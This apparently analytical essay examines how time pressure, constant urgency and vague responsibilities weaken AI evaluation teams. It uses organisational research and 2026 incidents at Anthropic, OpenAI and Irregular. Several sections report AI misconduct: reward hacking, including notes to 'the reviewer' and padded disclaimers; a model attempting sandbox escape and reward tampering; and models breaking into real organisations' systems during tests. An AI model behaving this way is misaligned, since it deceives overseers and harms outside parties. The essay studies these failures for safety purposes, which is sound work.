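The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies of accountants. In one, professional accountants performed better under time pressure and students performed worse. In the other, auditors who specialised in an industry felt less time pressure than those who didn't. These results suggest that a tight deadline is harder on people who are new to the work. Neither study shows how often auditors sign off early, so they can't support a claim about how much tight budgets increase early sign-off.

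The evidence on experience is mixed, however. In a software maintenance experiment covered by the same review, time pressure improved performance by 16 per cent among less knowledgeable participants and by 6 per cent among more knowledgeable ones.

### When pressure helps

Software testing has more in common with AI evaluation than patents do. It usually comes last, so delays at any earlier stage reduce the time left for it. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, respondents named time pressure more often than any other obstacle.

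Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering. Among studies that measured actual outcomes, nine supported the idea that at least moderate pressure makes people more efficient, and two contradicted it. Nine found that quality fell under pressure, and three found the opposite. Those three were weak evidence because in two the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the third reported only a simple correlation.

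In these experiments, efficiency often means the number of faults found per hour, which can rise while the total falls. If a tester finds eight faults with a four-hour deadline and six with a two-hour deadline, the shorter deadline raises efficiency from two faults per hour to three, but the tester misses two more faults. The total matters more to someone deciding whether to launch a product.

A 2014 experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues is some of the better evidence that pressure can be harmless. Students reviewed requirements (written descriptions of what software should do) and designed test cases. The researchers created pressure with a reward instead of a fixed time limit. The students under pressure got more done per hour on both tasks. They found fewer faults in the requirements, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and their test cases were about as good as the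 other students'.

This suggests that moderate pressure can cut wasted time from well-defined work without obvious damage, although an experiment can fail to detect a modest decline in quality.

Mäntylä and Itkonen found a clearer loss in an experiment with 130 students who tested software by hand. Students with less time found fewer faults overall, but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers together could find 71 per cent more faults for the same total effort. However, somebody would have to sort out the duplicate reports.

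An evaluation team could ask several people to spend a short time on the same transcripts. This would help only if they noticed different faults, and three people who follow the same narrow checklist will probably miss the same ones.

Pressure helped less in an experiment where participants wrote database queries. They didn't work any faster, and they got fewer simple queries right. The researchers thought the participants had no good way to speed up this kind of work. In a case study of a telecom company, time pressure was the root cause of 40 per cent of software defects, but of 70 per cent of those involving an inefficient or incorrect algorithm. Kuutila and colleagues take this as partial evidence that algorithmic work suffers more from time pressure than other tasks.

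Time pressure can have other benefits. In one experiment, people under pressure were more willing to report bad news, and in another they were less willing to continue with a troubled project. Both tendencies would be useful in an evaluation team. Researchers also tracked the eye movements of people choosing software to buy. Those with less time concentrated on the main topics and looked less at the details, but participants searched best when they had a time limit and had to justify their choice in writing.

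Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls because people spend less time on the work. If they are right, a calm team with three days would miss nearly as much as an anxious team with the same three days. Reassuring the team would do little, and it would need more days, more staff or a smaller task. The researchers also warn that studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the published evidence may overstate the harm of time pressure.

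### Do AI assistants relieve the pressure?

AI can take over much of the reading, but people still have to check what it flags. Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts and the model misbehaves in 100 of them. An AI reader catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, which leaves a human with 585 transcripts to check. At five minutes each, this takes about 49 hours, compared with 833 hours to read everything. One person still can't finish in three days, and no human sees the ten bad transcripts that the AI missed.

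Researchers at Microsoft saw a similar problem in a small trial. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce a research paper. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot however they liked. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's output.

The teams could generate material quickly but struggled to read and combine it. One participant complained that there was no time to take in the AI's results and make informed decisions about them. Two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team noticed the problem about half an hour in and decided not to use AI to design its experiment.

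The observers logged 33 interactions with the AI tools. The teams accepted one result unchanged, modified five and rejected none. The other 27 interactions had no recorded decision.

The records are incomplete for 27 results, but Sankaran and Banerjee warn against concluding that the teams used these results without checking them. An observer could log a decision only if the team made it visibly. People may have decided privately or put the decision off, and the observers may have been too busy to record everything.

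The trial also had no group that worked without AI, and nobody independently graded the papers. The same teams might have struggled just as much with 100 minutes and no AI. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge this and treat the trial as a source of ideas for better experiments. They also ran an automated system that wrote a complete paper in the time that remained, but nobody graded that paper either.

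Farach and colleagues tested different ways of using AI with 388 employees of a retailer. Some worked in pairs, talked through a task and then had an AI tool draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, though differences in session timing and in who dropped out make the cause uncertain. Still, giving a team's members good AI tools does not guarantee that the team will work better.

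### How much carries over to AI evaluation

The patent study is most useful for predicting the direction of mistakes, as long as evaluation has a similar default when checking is unfinished. It often does, because the launch goes ahead unless testers find something alarming. A developer could reverse that default by promising not to launch until it had ruled out a particular danger.

Such a promise would also need to specify what counts as ruling it out. Otherwise a developer whose tests have become too easy could rely on staff impressions instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

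The size of the patent effect is much harder to apply to AI evaluation. Patent examiners handle a steady stream of similar applications and can learn to work within a new time limit. Evaluators face a new model each time, and some say their time has shrunk from weeks to days. Both differences could make the effect larger for evaluators. However, evaluators can prepare tests in advance and run many automatically, which could make it smaller.

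The drug study gives reason to interpret the record of AI launches cautiously. A model with a short testing window may also come from a company under heavy competitive pressure, and that pressure could cause other problems. Comparing rushed and unrushed models would require many more cases than the handful whose testing windows are public. Even with 314 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues had only about two dozen bad outcomes to compare.

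The software experiments probably apply best to structured work, such as reviewing test instructions or writing cases for a known risk. A moderate deadline might do little harm there. Elicitation seems closer to the database task, since there's no obvious way to come up with a good idea for a prompt in half the time. Many participants were also students with little at stake, whereas an evaluator may know that a launch depends on the result.

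The research sprint comes closest to the working conditions of an evaluation team, because AI researchers used AI tools against a deadline, but it is also the weakest study for establishing cause and effect. The teams were writing a paper, so their experience offers little evidence about elicitation or repeat runs. It is still a reason for evaluation teams to set aside time to read before they generate more output.

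None of these experiments can show what months of constant pressure would do to a team. Kuutila and colleagues point out that the resulting stress and burnout might not be visible in a single software project, let alone in a lab experiment.

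## What happens when the urgency never ends?

A team that is always in a hurry has no date to plan around, so it tends to do whatever seems most pressing that day. It also puts off repairing its own tools, which makes the next rush harder. Research on other kinds of project teams explains how this could happen to evaluators, and in 2026 Anthropic described something very similar in its training work.

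### What a date does for a team

*Time and Transition in Work Teams* (Gersick, 1988) followed eight project groups from their first meeting to their last, including student teams, a bank task force and a group of hospital administrators. Their projects lasted from a week to six months. Each group settled on an approach at its first meeting and kept to it, sometimes with little visible progress. About halfway to the deadline, the members dropped much of the old plan, rechecked what the people who had requested the work wanted, and adopted a new approach that lasted until the end.

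The change came near the halfway point in both short and long projects, which suggests that members were reacting to the calendar rather than to a stage of the work. Gersick found a similar pattern a year later in a laboratory, with student groups that had one hour to write an advertisement.

Halfway through an evaluation that lasts ten working days, the team can stop and ask whether its prompts are working, or whether the developer needs an answer to a different question. A team told to finish "as soon as possible" has no halfway point, so it has no obvious time to ask.

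A launch date that keeps moving is little better. Suppose a team drops a two-week study on day five to meet a launch on day 10. If the developer then delays the launch twice, by five days each time, the team never has a good time to resume the study.

All eight of Gersick's groups had a deadline, so her study can't show what groups without one do. Perhaps something else makes them reorganise, such as a new manager or a bad result. It is reasonable to infer that they would do so less reliably.

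### Why the urgent task wins

People also seem to like urgent tasks for their own sake. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which participants chose between tasks that paid different amounts. More of them chose the worse-paid task when a shorter deadline made it look urgent, even though they had plenty of time to finish either task.

The effect was weaker when the researchers drew attention to the payoffs at the moment of choice, and stronger among people who thought of themselves as busy, which describes an evaluation team in launch week. The stakes in the experiments were tiny, however, and an evaluator's urgent tasks are often urgent for good reason. If people need a number for a four o'clock launch meeting, producing it is sensible. The experiments are more relevant to the fifth such request in a week, when the team could have said no and repaired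 its grading script instead.

For *The Time Famine* (1999), Perlow spent nine months with a team of software engineers developing a new product. Colleagues interrupted them so often, usually to ask for help with something urgent, that they did the work that needed concentration early in the morning, at night or at weekends. Some of that work ran late and became the next crisis, which led to more interruptions.

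Managers made this worse without meaning to. They rewarded engineers who stepped in to rescue a project and hardly noticed those whose work never needed rescuing. Perlow then got the team to try "quiet time", set hours when interruptions weren't allowed, and many of the engineers said they got more done. She studied only one team, though, and people may work differently when a researcher is paying attention to them.

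Evaluation teams are small, so only one person may understand the sandbox or the scoring software. Everyone who has a problem will interrupt that person, who is also most able to prevent the problems. Quiet time would help only if someone else could handle a real emergency, such as a model attacking systems outside the test.

Work on large language models also makes it hard to know when to stop. Interconnects' *Burning out* compares training these models to competitive rowing and describes distant goals, small daily tasks and only a few chances a year to compare results with the best competitors. A researcher who can't tell whether the process is working has little basis for deciding that today's work is enough. The essay is about building models, but an evaluator who has failed to find a dangerous ability is in a similar position, because another day of prompting might reveal one.

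### Leaders who set the pace

Time pressure does less damage when someone organises the team's time. *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?* (Maruping et al., 2015) surveyed more than 100 project teams about time pressure, how well members planned and coordinated, and how the team leader managed the schedule. The paper calls this last part temporal leadership, which includes setting interim dates, coordinating when people finish their parts and leaving time for problems.

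Moderate time pressure was associated with better coordination, which in turn was associated with better performance. Beyond some point, more pressure was associated with worse coordination. Teams with strong temporal leadership coped better with high pressure than teams without it.

Surveys like this can't show whether the scheduling or the success came first. A leader may find it easier to keep a schedule in a team that is already doing well, and members of a successful team may remember their leader as better organised. The finding still fits with Gersick's, since an interim date gives a team a halfway point even if nobody has set a final date.

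The head of an evaluation team can set interim dates even if she doesn't control the launch. She could decide that the team will choose its final prompts on Thursday and stop running tests the following Tuesday, whatever happens to the launch date. Before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI's preparedness team did some of this by scheduling dry runs and agreeing on a fallback model. But interim dates are useless if senior managers override them every few days, and they don't give a team the spare weeks it needs to rebuild its tools.

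### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explained why teams so rarely find those weeks. They start from the idea that a team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it can produce per hour, which they call its capability. Capability declines unless someone maintains it. Machines wear out, software accumulates quick fixes and people forget their training.

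A team that falls behind can work harder, by putting in longer hours or by moving hours from maintenance to production. Or it can improve its capability, by repairing tools or finding a better method. Working harder raises output right away, while improvement takes time away from production now and raises output only later, if it works at all.

When a team skips maintenance, its output rises immediately and its capability barely changes at first, so the shortcut seems harmless. Weeks later, capability has fallen and the team is behind again. It now has even less time for maintenance, so it takes another shortcut.

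Managers can easily mistake low output for a lack of effort. They apply pressure, output rises for a while, and they feel vindicated. When output falls again, more pressure seems the obvious response. Repenning and Sterman (2002) traced this pattern in two improvement programmes at a large carmaker, one successful and one not. Their case studies and simulations make a good argument that this pattern exists but can't show how common it is.

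Evaluators may be especially prone to the trap because their tests can become too easy even when the team maintains them, as Anthropic's hacking tests did with Claude Opus 4.6. The team has to keep building harder tests just to measure new models as well as it measured the old ones.

### A backlog with invented numbers

A simple example shows how the trap develops. All of the numbers in it are invented.

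Suppose a team's job is to review test environments, each made up of a task, a simulated workspace and a scoring rule, before anyone relies on them. Each week 100 new ones arrive, and the team can review 80. People start using the unreviewed ones anyway, and some of them break. For every 100 environments in the backlog, the team completes five fewer reviews a week because it has to spend that time on repairs.

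If the backlog is *B* at the start of a week, the team completes 80 − 0.05*B* reviews during it. The backlog at the end of the week is therefore

*B* + 100 − (80 − 0.05*B*) = 1.05*B* + 20

The backlog is 20 after one week and about 252 after ten. Without the repairs it would be 200 after ten weeks, so most of the early growth comes from taking in more work than the team can handle. Repairs account for more of the growth over time. After 33 weeks the backlog is about 1,600, and the team reviews nothing because repairs take up all of its time.

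Suppose the team stops new arrivals after week 10. The backlog falls to 184, then 113, then 39, and the team clears it in the fourth week. If the team waits until week 20, the backlog reaches 661 and takes 11 weeks to clear, nearly three times as long.

If the team uses a stoppage only to catch up, its capacity stays at 80 a week. Once 100 a week start arriving again, the backlog grows back to about 252 in ten weeks.

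The team could instead improve its tools from the start. Say it gives up 20 reviews a week for the first five weeks to build an automatic checker, which then raises its weekly capacity from 80 to 120.

| End of week | Backlog if the team only reviews | Backlog if it builds the checker first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111 | 221 |
| 8 | 191 | 193 |
| 10 | 252 | 172 |
| 20 | 661 | 28 |

The team that builds the checker has a larger backlog than the other team for eight weeks. A manager who compares the two teams at week five will see that the checker team is twice as far behind, and may well cancel the checker just as it is about to help. If the team keeps going, it clears the backlog in week 22.

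The checker also has to raise capacity enough. With 221 in the backlog, raising it to 110 reviews a week would not be sufficient, even though that is more than arrives. Repairs would take the time of 11 reviews a week, leaving 99, and the backlog would keep growing slowly. A team that starts improving late may therefore need a better tool and a stoppage together.

Real teams can also review faster by checking less, an option the example leaves out. The backlog then disappears from the weekly figures, but the faults remain in the environments. This may be the most dangerous response because it looks like success.

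### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. These were not evaluations but environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A badly built environment can teach a model to cheat by letting it collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

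Anthropic had already had a warning in February, when it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

By then, Anthropic had automated much of its checking. Software reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. Problems began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the mistake to misconfigured software and found other faults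 caused by messy code that had built up over time.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and set a common specification for environments and rewards. The people who had built the environments used the time to test and fix them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults.

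Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't explain why. Reviewers might do this because they are overworked or because they have seen many false alarms. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings and trying to make the warnings more precise, which would help in either case.

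The mechanism is the same as in the invented example because the work is similar. Training and test environments both consist of a task, a workspace and a scoring rule, and either can contain an impossible task or a rule that accepts cheating. In both cases, software can find many candidates for repair, but someone has to judge them, and unfixed faults create more work later. Charts of how many environments a team has built would look good throughout, despite these problems.

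A faulty evaluation misleads people about a model, however, while a faulty training environment can change the model itself. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the simulated cybersecurity incidents. The experiment shows that faulty environments can do serious damage, but it used only faulty ones, whereas most of those in Anthropic's ordinary mix had passed. The company hypothesises that the faults it missed contributed to its models' break-ins at outside organisations.

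Anthropic's account fits the capability trap fairly well. Old faults had accumulated in the software, a growing load overwhelmed the reviewers, and the company had to stop production to improve its tools. But it hasn't published the size of its backlog or how its reviewers spent their time. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the 10 per cent isn't evidence that the rush made the environments worse.

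During the freeze, Anthropic cleared faults and also rebuilt the review process. It took a similar approach to security that spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Such conditions protect improvement work better than an end date does, because a team can't meet them just by waiting.

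Even so, a company can escape the trap in one department while another remains in it. Anthropic acknowledged that its security drive had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. In July it disclosed that its models had reached real computer systems from a test environment where internet access had been left open by mistake.

An evaluation team would also find it harder to call a freeze. Anthropic made its own training environments and could stop changing them, but evaluators don't decide when the next model arrives. An outside group can decline a job, but the launch may then go ahead without its test.

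### "Perpetual sprints" at OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care its work now needs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* also quotes the essay's phrase "perpetual sprints".

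Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and led transparency work on its safety team. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Probably few people have seen as many of OpenAI's launches at the stage when test results are written up for publication.

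However, his job was to explain the models, and he wasn't a programmer or data scientist, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He is therefore a strong witness on the pace of work and how the company prepared its reports, but less able to judge whether a particular test was technically adequate. He was also criticising a former employer in public, though in measured terms. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the culture.

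Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. In his view, this "guarantees periodic failures". He told NPR, in an interview carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the approach had worked well when the products were chatbots, but he thinks it stopped being good enough once models could act on their own in the world. He wants AI companies to borrow from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

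Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but that the speed of work made this next to impossible. Repenning and Sterman's argument about the capability trap would predict this, since changing how a company works is a kind of improvement and takes time away from the next launch. But this is one man's explanation for leaving, and people who stayed might tell it differently.

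In remarks quoted by thezvi, Joshua Achiam, who stayed at OpenAI, called the criticism substantive and correct at its core. He said that ways of organising safety work that were adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Agreement from a current employee is stronger evidence than another resignation would be, because he had less to gain by it.

OpenAI responded that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

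The claim about pauses has some support. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it strengthened their safeguards, and in the same week as Robinson's essay it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. But the statement doesn't address Robinson's complaint about the periods between pauses. It also leaves open whether the staff who test models had time to rebuild their tools during a pause, or spent that time dealing with the incident that led to the pause.

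### The case for moving quickly

A serious safety argument for releasing models quickly is that real use turns up problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, users quickly noticed the flattery in GPT-4o, which another month of testing might not have caught.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a new model that could work alone for long periods misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A team that had only planned, without using the model, would have prepared for the wrong failures.

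This is a good argument for early, limited use, but OpenAI's example is weak support for always working fast. The company learned from the failures because it stopped and spent time on them. If it had moved straight on to the next model, it would have known about the new problems but had no new tests for them.

In an exchange that thezvi reprinted, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regrets helping to popularise the phrase "iterative deployment". He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up shipping without teaching anyone anything. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon replied that the approach had been "a massive success". He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale up much further, iterative deployment is how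 people found out.

roon's answer works for failures that people can notice and recover from. Robinson's fear is of a model that its makers can't shut down, and a company can't learn from that by trying it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the next surprise could be, which neither side can show from past launches.

For ordinary failures, the disagreement is easier to test. A company could publish how many faults each release uncovered and how many it fixed before the next one. Suppose every release uncovers ten faults and the team has time to fix eight before the next. By the sixth release, the team has found 50 faults that planning might have missed, and ten are still in the product.

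## What happens when nobody has said who is responsible for what?

A team with enough time can still do the wrong work if nobody has told it what the evaluation is for. The instruction "Check that the model is safe before launch" could mean measuring what the model can do, deciding whether to clear it for release, or producing a section of the system card.

Suppose a team has ten days to test a model. By day six the model is solving a third of a set of hard hacking tasks, and one tester has an idea for a tool that might raise its score. If the job is to measure the model's ability, the team should spend the remaining days on the tool. If the job is to clear the release, a higher score matters if the limit is half the tasks, but not if it is a quarter, because the model has already crossed it. If the job is to produce a report, the team already has a score and can start writing.

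A team that doesn't know which job it has will probably come to prioritize the report, because people will notice if it isn't ready on Friday but can't see how much higher the score would have been with the tool.

A clear mandate also names who decides what result would matter, preferably before there is a result. When a researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the model was already public, and people began arguing about whether the test was sound. Apollo and Anthropic avoided some of this with Claude Opus 4.6 by agreeing that Apollo's brief work should not count as evidence either way.

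### What role ambiguity does to people's work

Psychologists have studied this problem since *Organizational Stress* (1964), by Robert Kahn and four colleagues. They surveyed American workers and interviewed people in industrial companies and the coworkers who made demands on them. People who were unsure what their job required tended to be tenser and less satisfied. Kahn's team thought this ambiguity came from large and complex organisations, rapid change, and managers who don't share information.

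Rizzo, House and Lirtzman turned the idea into a questionnaire in *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (1970), and many later studies used it. People rate how far they agree with statements about their job, such as that they know what their responsibilities are and that they know how much authority they have. An evaluator could easily agree with the first but not the second, if she knows that she has to run the hacking tests but not whether she can delay a launch to repeat them.

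In 2000 Tubre and Collins combined many such studies and found a modest correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of people with clearer-than-average jobs perform better than average, compared with 43 per cent of people with vaguer jobs. Role conflict, in which people know what others want but the demands are incompatible, had a correlation of only −0.07 with performance.

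Evaluators complain mostly about conflict, such as having to be thorough and finish by Friday. Someone who sees that two demands clash can at least ask a manager to choose between them. That may be why conflict does less damage than ambiguity, but the correlations can't confirm it. They also can't show that ambiguity causes poor work, since managers may give weak performers less guidance. None of the jobs studied involved testing AI models, where one missed fault can matter more than a year of average performance.

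### How mandates become vague

OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year or so that the engineer Calvin French-Owen worked there. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he recalls that when he arrived, he asked about the research roadmap for the next quarter. The answer was "this doesn't exist", though he adds that one exists now.

Researchers at OpenAI largely chose their own problems, and the team planning to do a piece of work usually made the decisions about it. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, were circulating before it decided to launch one. French-Owen also found about half a dozen code libraries that did much the same job.

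By his account, problems that researchers considered boring or already solved probably didn't get worked on. For evaluation, this is more worrying than duplicated work, which is at least easy to notice. Checking that a sandbox has no internet connection is boring, and most people would assume someone had already done it.

French-Owen worked on products and didn't describe the teams that test models for dangerous abilities. He liked the culture and left without a quarrel, so he had no grievance to color his account of missing plans. He thought leaders were closely involved and wrote that there were "no absentee leaders". A company can therefore have attentive executives and still leave it unclear who should do a dull but necessary job.

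In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), an essay about the American women's liberation movement, Jo Freeman argued that a group without a formal structure always develops an informal one, usually built on friendships. People outside the circle of friends don't know how the group makes decisions, and they can't challenge the people who make them because officially nobody is in charge.

An evaluation team could have the same problem. A tester with a worrying result may need to know which researcher the head of the launch listens to. Someone who joined three years ago probably knows, while a new employee or a contractor doesn't. Freeman wrote from experience in political groups and measured nothing, but her argument explains how a flat team can seem open to its longer-serving members and closed to everyone else.

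Written rules don't necessarily solve this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, privacy and safety of AI products. In more than 100 of them, researchers found policies and tools too general to apply to development work. One survey of more than 1,000 senior executives found that companies struggled to use published guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of building a system.

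Studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Their policies would still have looked complete to an outsider.

### When a loose structure works

Research is hard to assign in advance because nobody knows which idea will succeed. French-Owen makes this case for OpenAI, and his best example is Codex, which a team of about 17 people built in seven weeks. When they needed more engineers to meet the launch date, two joined the next day, without waiting for a quarterly plan. The team was mostly senior, and he says it needed little direction but a fair amount of coordination.

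Some evaluation work benefits from the same freedom. METR found many of o3's attempts to cheat because its staff followed up on suspicious scores and kept reading. If a manager had fixed every task in advance, the staff might not have had time for that.

Freeman herself thought that unstructured groups could work well if they were small, were made up of similar people, had a specific task, and communicated a great deal. Their members also had to be able to do each other's jobs. Many evaluation teams meet most of these conditions but not the last, since often only one person understands the sandbox. Communication also becomes harder when an outside company builds part of the test.

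Codex also had the advantage that its users would quickly notice if it didn't work, so the team had a reason to find and fix problems that nobody had taken responsibility for. An unwanted internet connection doesn't stop a sandbox from working for testers, and may even make it work better, so they have less reason to look for one.

### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. This is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). Blaming the person at the top is simple, but that person may have known nothing about the decision. If the whole organisation is blamed instead, no individual has to explain anything.

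Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person should have known. But to judge that, an investigator has to find out whose job it was to know, and a vague mandate leaves that unclear.

Adding people can make a check less reliable if each relies on the others. Suppose a careful tester who tries every route out of a sandbox finds an open internet connection 90 per cent of the time. A single tester who always does the check will miss it 10 per cent of the time. Two who always do it independently will both miss it only 1 per cent of the time.

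Now suppose that each of the two testers expects the other to make the check, so each makes it only half the time. Each then finds the connection 45 per cent of the time, and the chance that both miss it is 0.55², or about 30 per cent. Together they are about three times as likely to miss it as one tester who knows the job is hers. They do better than her only if each makes the check more than about three-quarters of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on anyone being lazy, because each tester has a sensible reason to spend the time on something else.

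### The evaluations Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of the company's models on capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. While trying to complete the exercises, the models broke into real organisations' computer systems.

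Anthropic blamed the open connection on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes it to the same misunderstanding. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access in its environments as "unintentionally made available". Anthropic's July report doesn't include what each company thought the other had agreed to do, which would matter most for deciding who was responsible.

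The tests involved at least five duties. Someone had to configure the environment, verify that it was sealed, instruct the model, monitor what it did and stop it if necessary.

Configuring the environments is the easiest task to assign, since Irregular built them all. It is less clear who ran the evaluations. Anthropic says it regularly runs such evaluations before a release, while ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular operated the environments. Both could be true if Anthropic started the runs on machines that Irregular maintained, but then each company could easily expect the other to check the network.

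Nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for verifying the test environment. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem, and that safeguards on both sides could have prevented the incidents. In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. A mistake by whoever configured it was therefore unlikely to be caught before the models started work.

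The two companies shared the job of instructing the models. In its prompt, Anthropic stated that there was no internet access but did not limit where the models could look for the flag. Irregular named the fictional company that the models were to attack in one exercise, and a real website had the same name. Either decision would have been fairly harmless in a sealed environment, but together with the open internet connection, they led a model to a real company that it mistook for its target.

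Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs in these incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to raise an alarm.

The incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and its first search, of 141,006 runs, missed one from January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic identified the missing test sessions in August, which led it to the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents of similar severity, and disclosed the fourth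 incident on 9 September.

The January incident also shows what can happen when nobody is ready to stop a run. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete. It tried eight times to end the task but couldn't, and then looked for other ways to finish, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A person watching could have ended the run during any of those attempts.

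| Duty | Who held it, according to the companies and press reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring | Irregular, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic | The test machines had internet access |
| Verifying | Nobody named | Neither company knew about the connection |
| Instructing | Anthropic for the prompt, Irregular for at least one fictional target | The prompt was wrong about the internet and set no limits; a target shared its name with a real website |
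| Monitoring | Both companies, to an unclear extent | The incidents went unnoticed for months |
| Stopping | Anthropic for its testing programme; nobody named for a single run | A model could not end its own task |

Anthropic had the authority to stop its tests. It began its review on Thursday 23 July and halted all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts that suggested internet access. It had identified three incidents by Friday and notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday. Anthropic had not used this authority in the months before because nobody knew there was a reason to.

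Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. OpenAI's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), describes an environment that was meant to be isolated and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, as in one of Anthropic's incidents.

The similarity suggests that the companies shared a weakness, and perhaps the same exercise. A contractor with several large clients can spread one mistake to all of them, especially if each client trusts the contractor's reputation and doesn't check. Anthropic has admitted to relying on the configuration. The others may have done the same, but a shared fault alone doesn't prove it.

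### Where the blame goes

Irregular's tests are useful for comparing theories about blame because the companies have published more than usual. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to holding anyone accountable when computers cause harm. One of them, the problem of many hands, fits this case well because two companies contributed to the failure, and they publicly explain it as a misunderstanding that they attribute to neither company.

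Nissenbaum also thought that people excuse too much by treating bugs as inevitable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all describe the problem as an accident or a misconfiguration, which could excuse it in this way. But a tester could have found the open internet connection by trying to load a web page from inside the environment. Anthropic doesn't claim that the fault was unavoidable, so this barrier explains less than the first.

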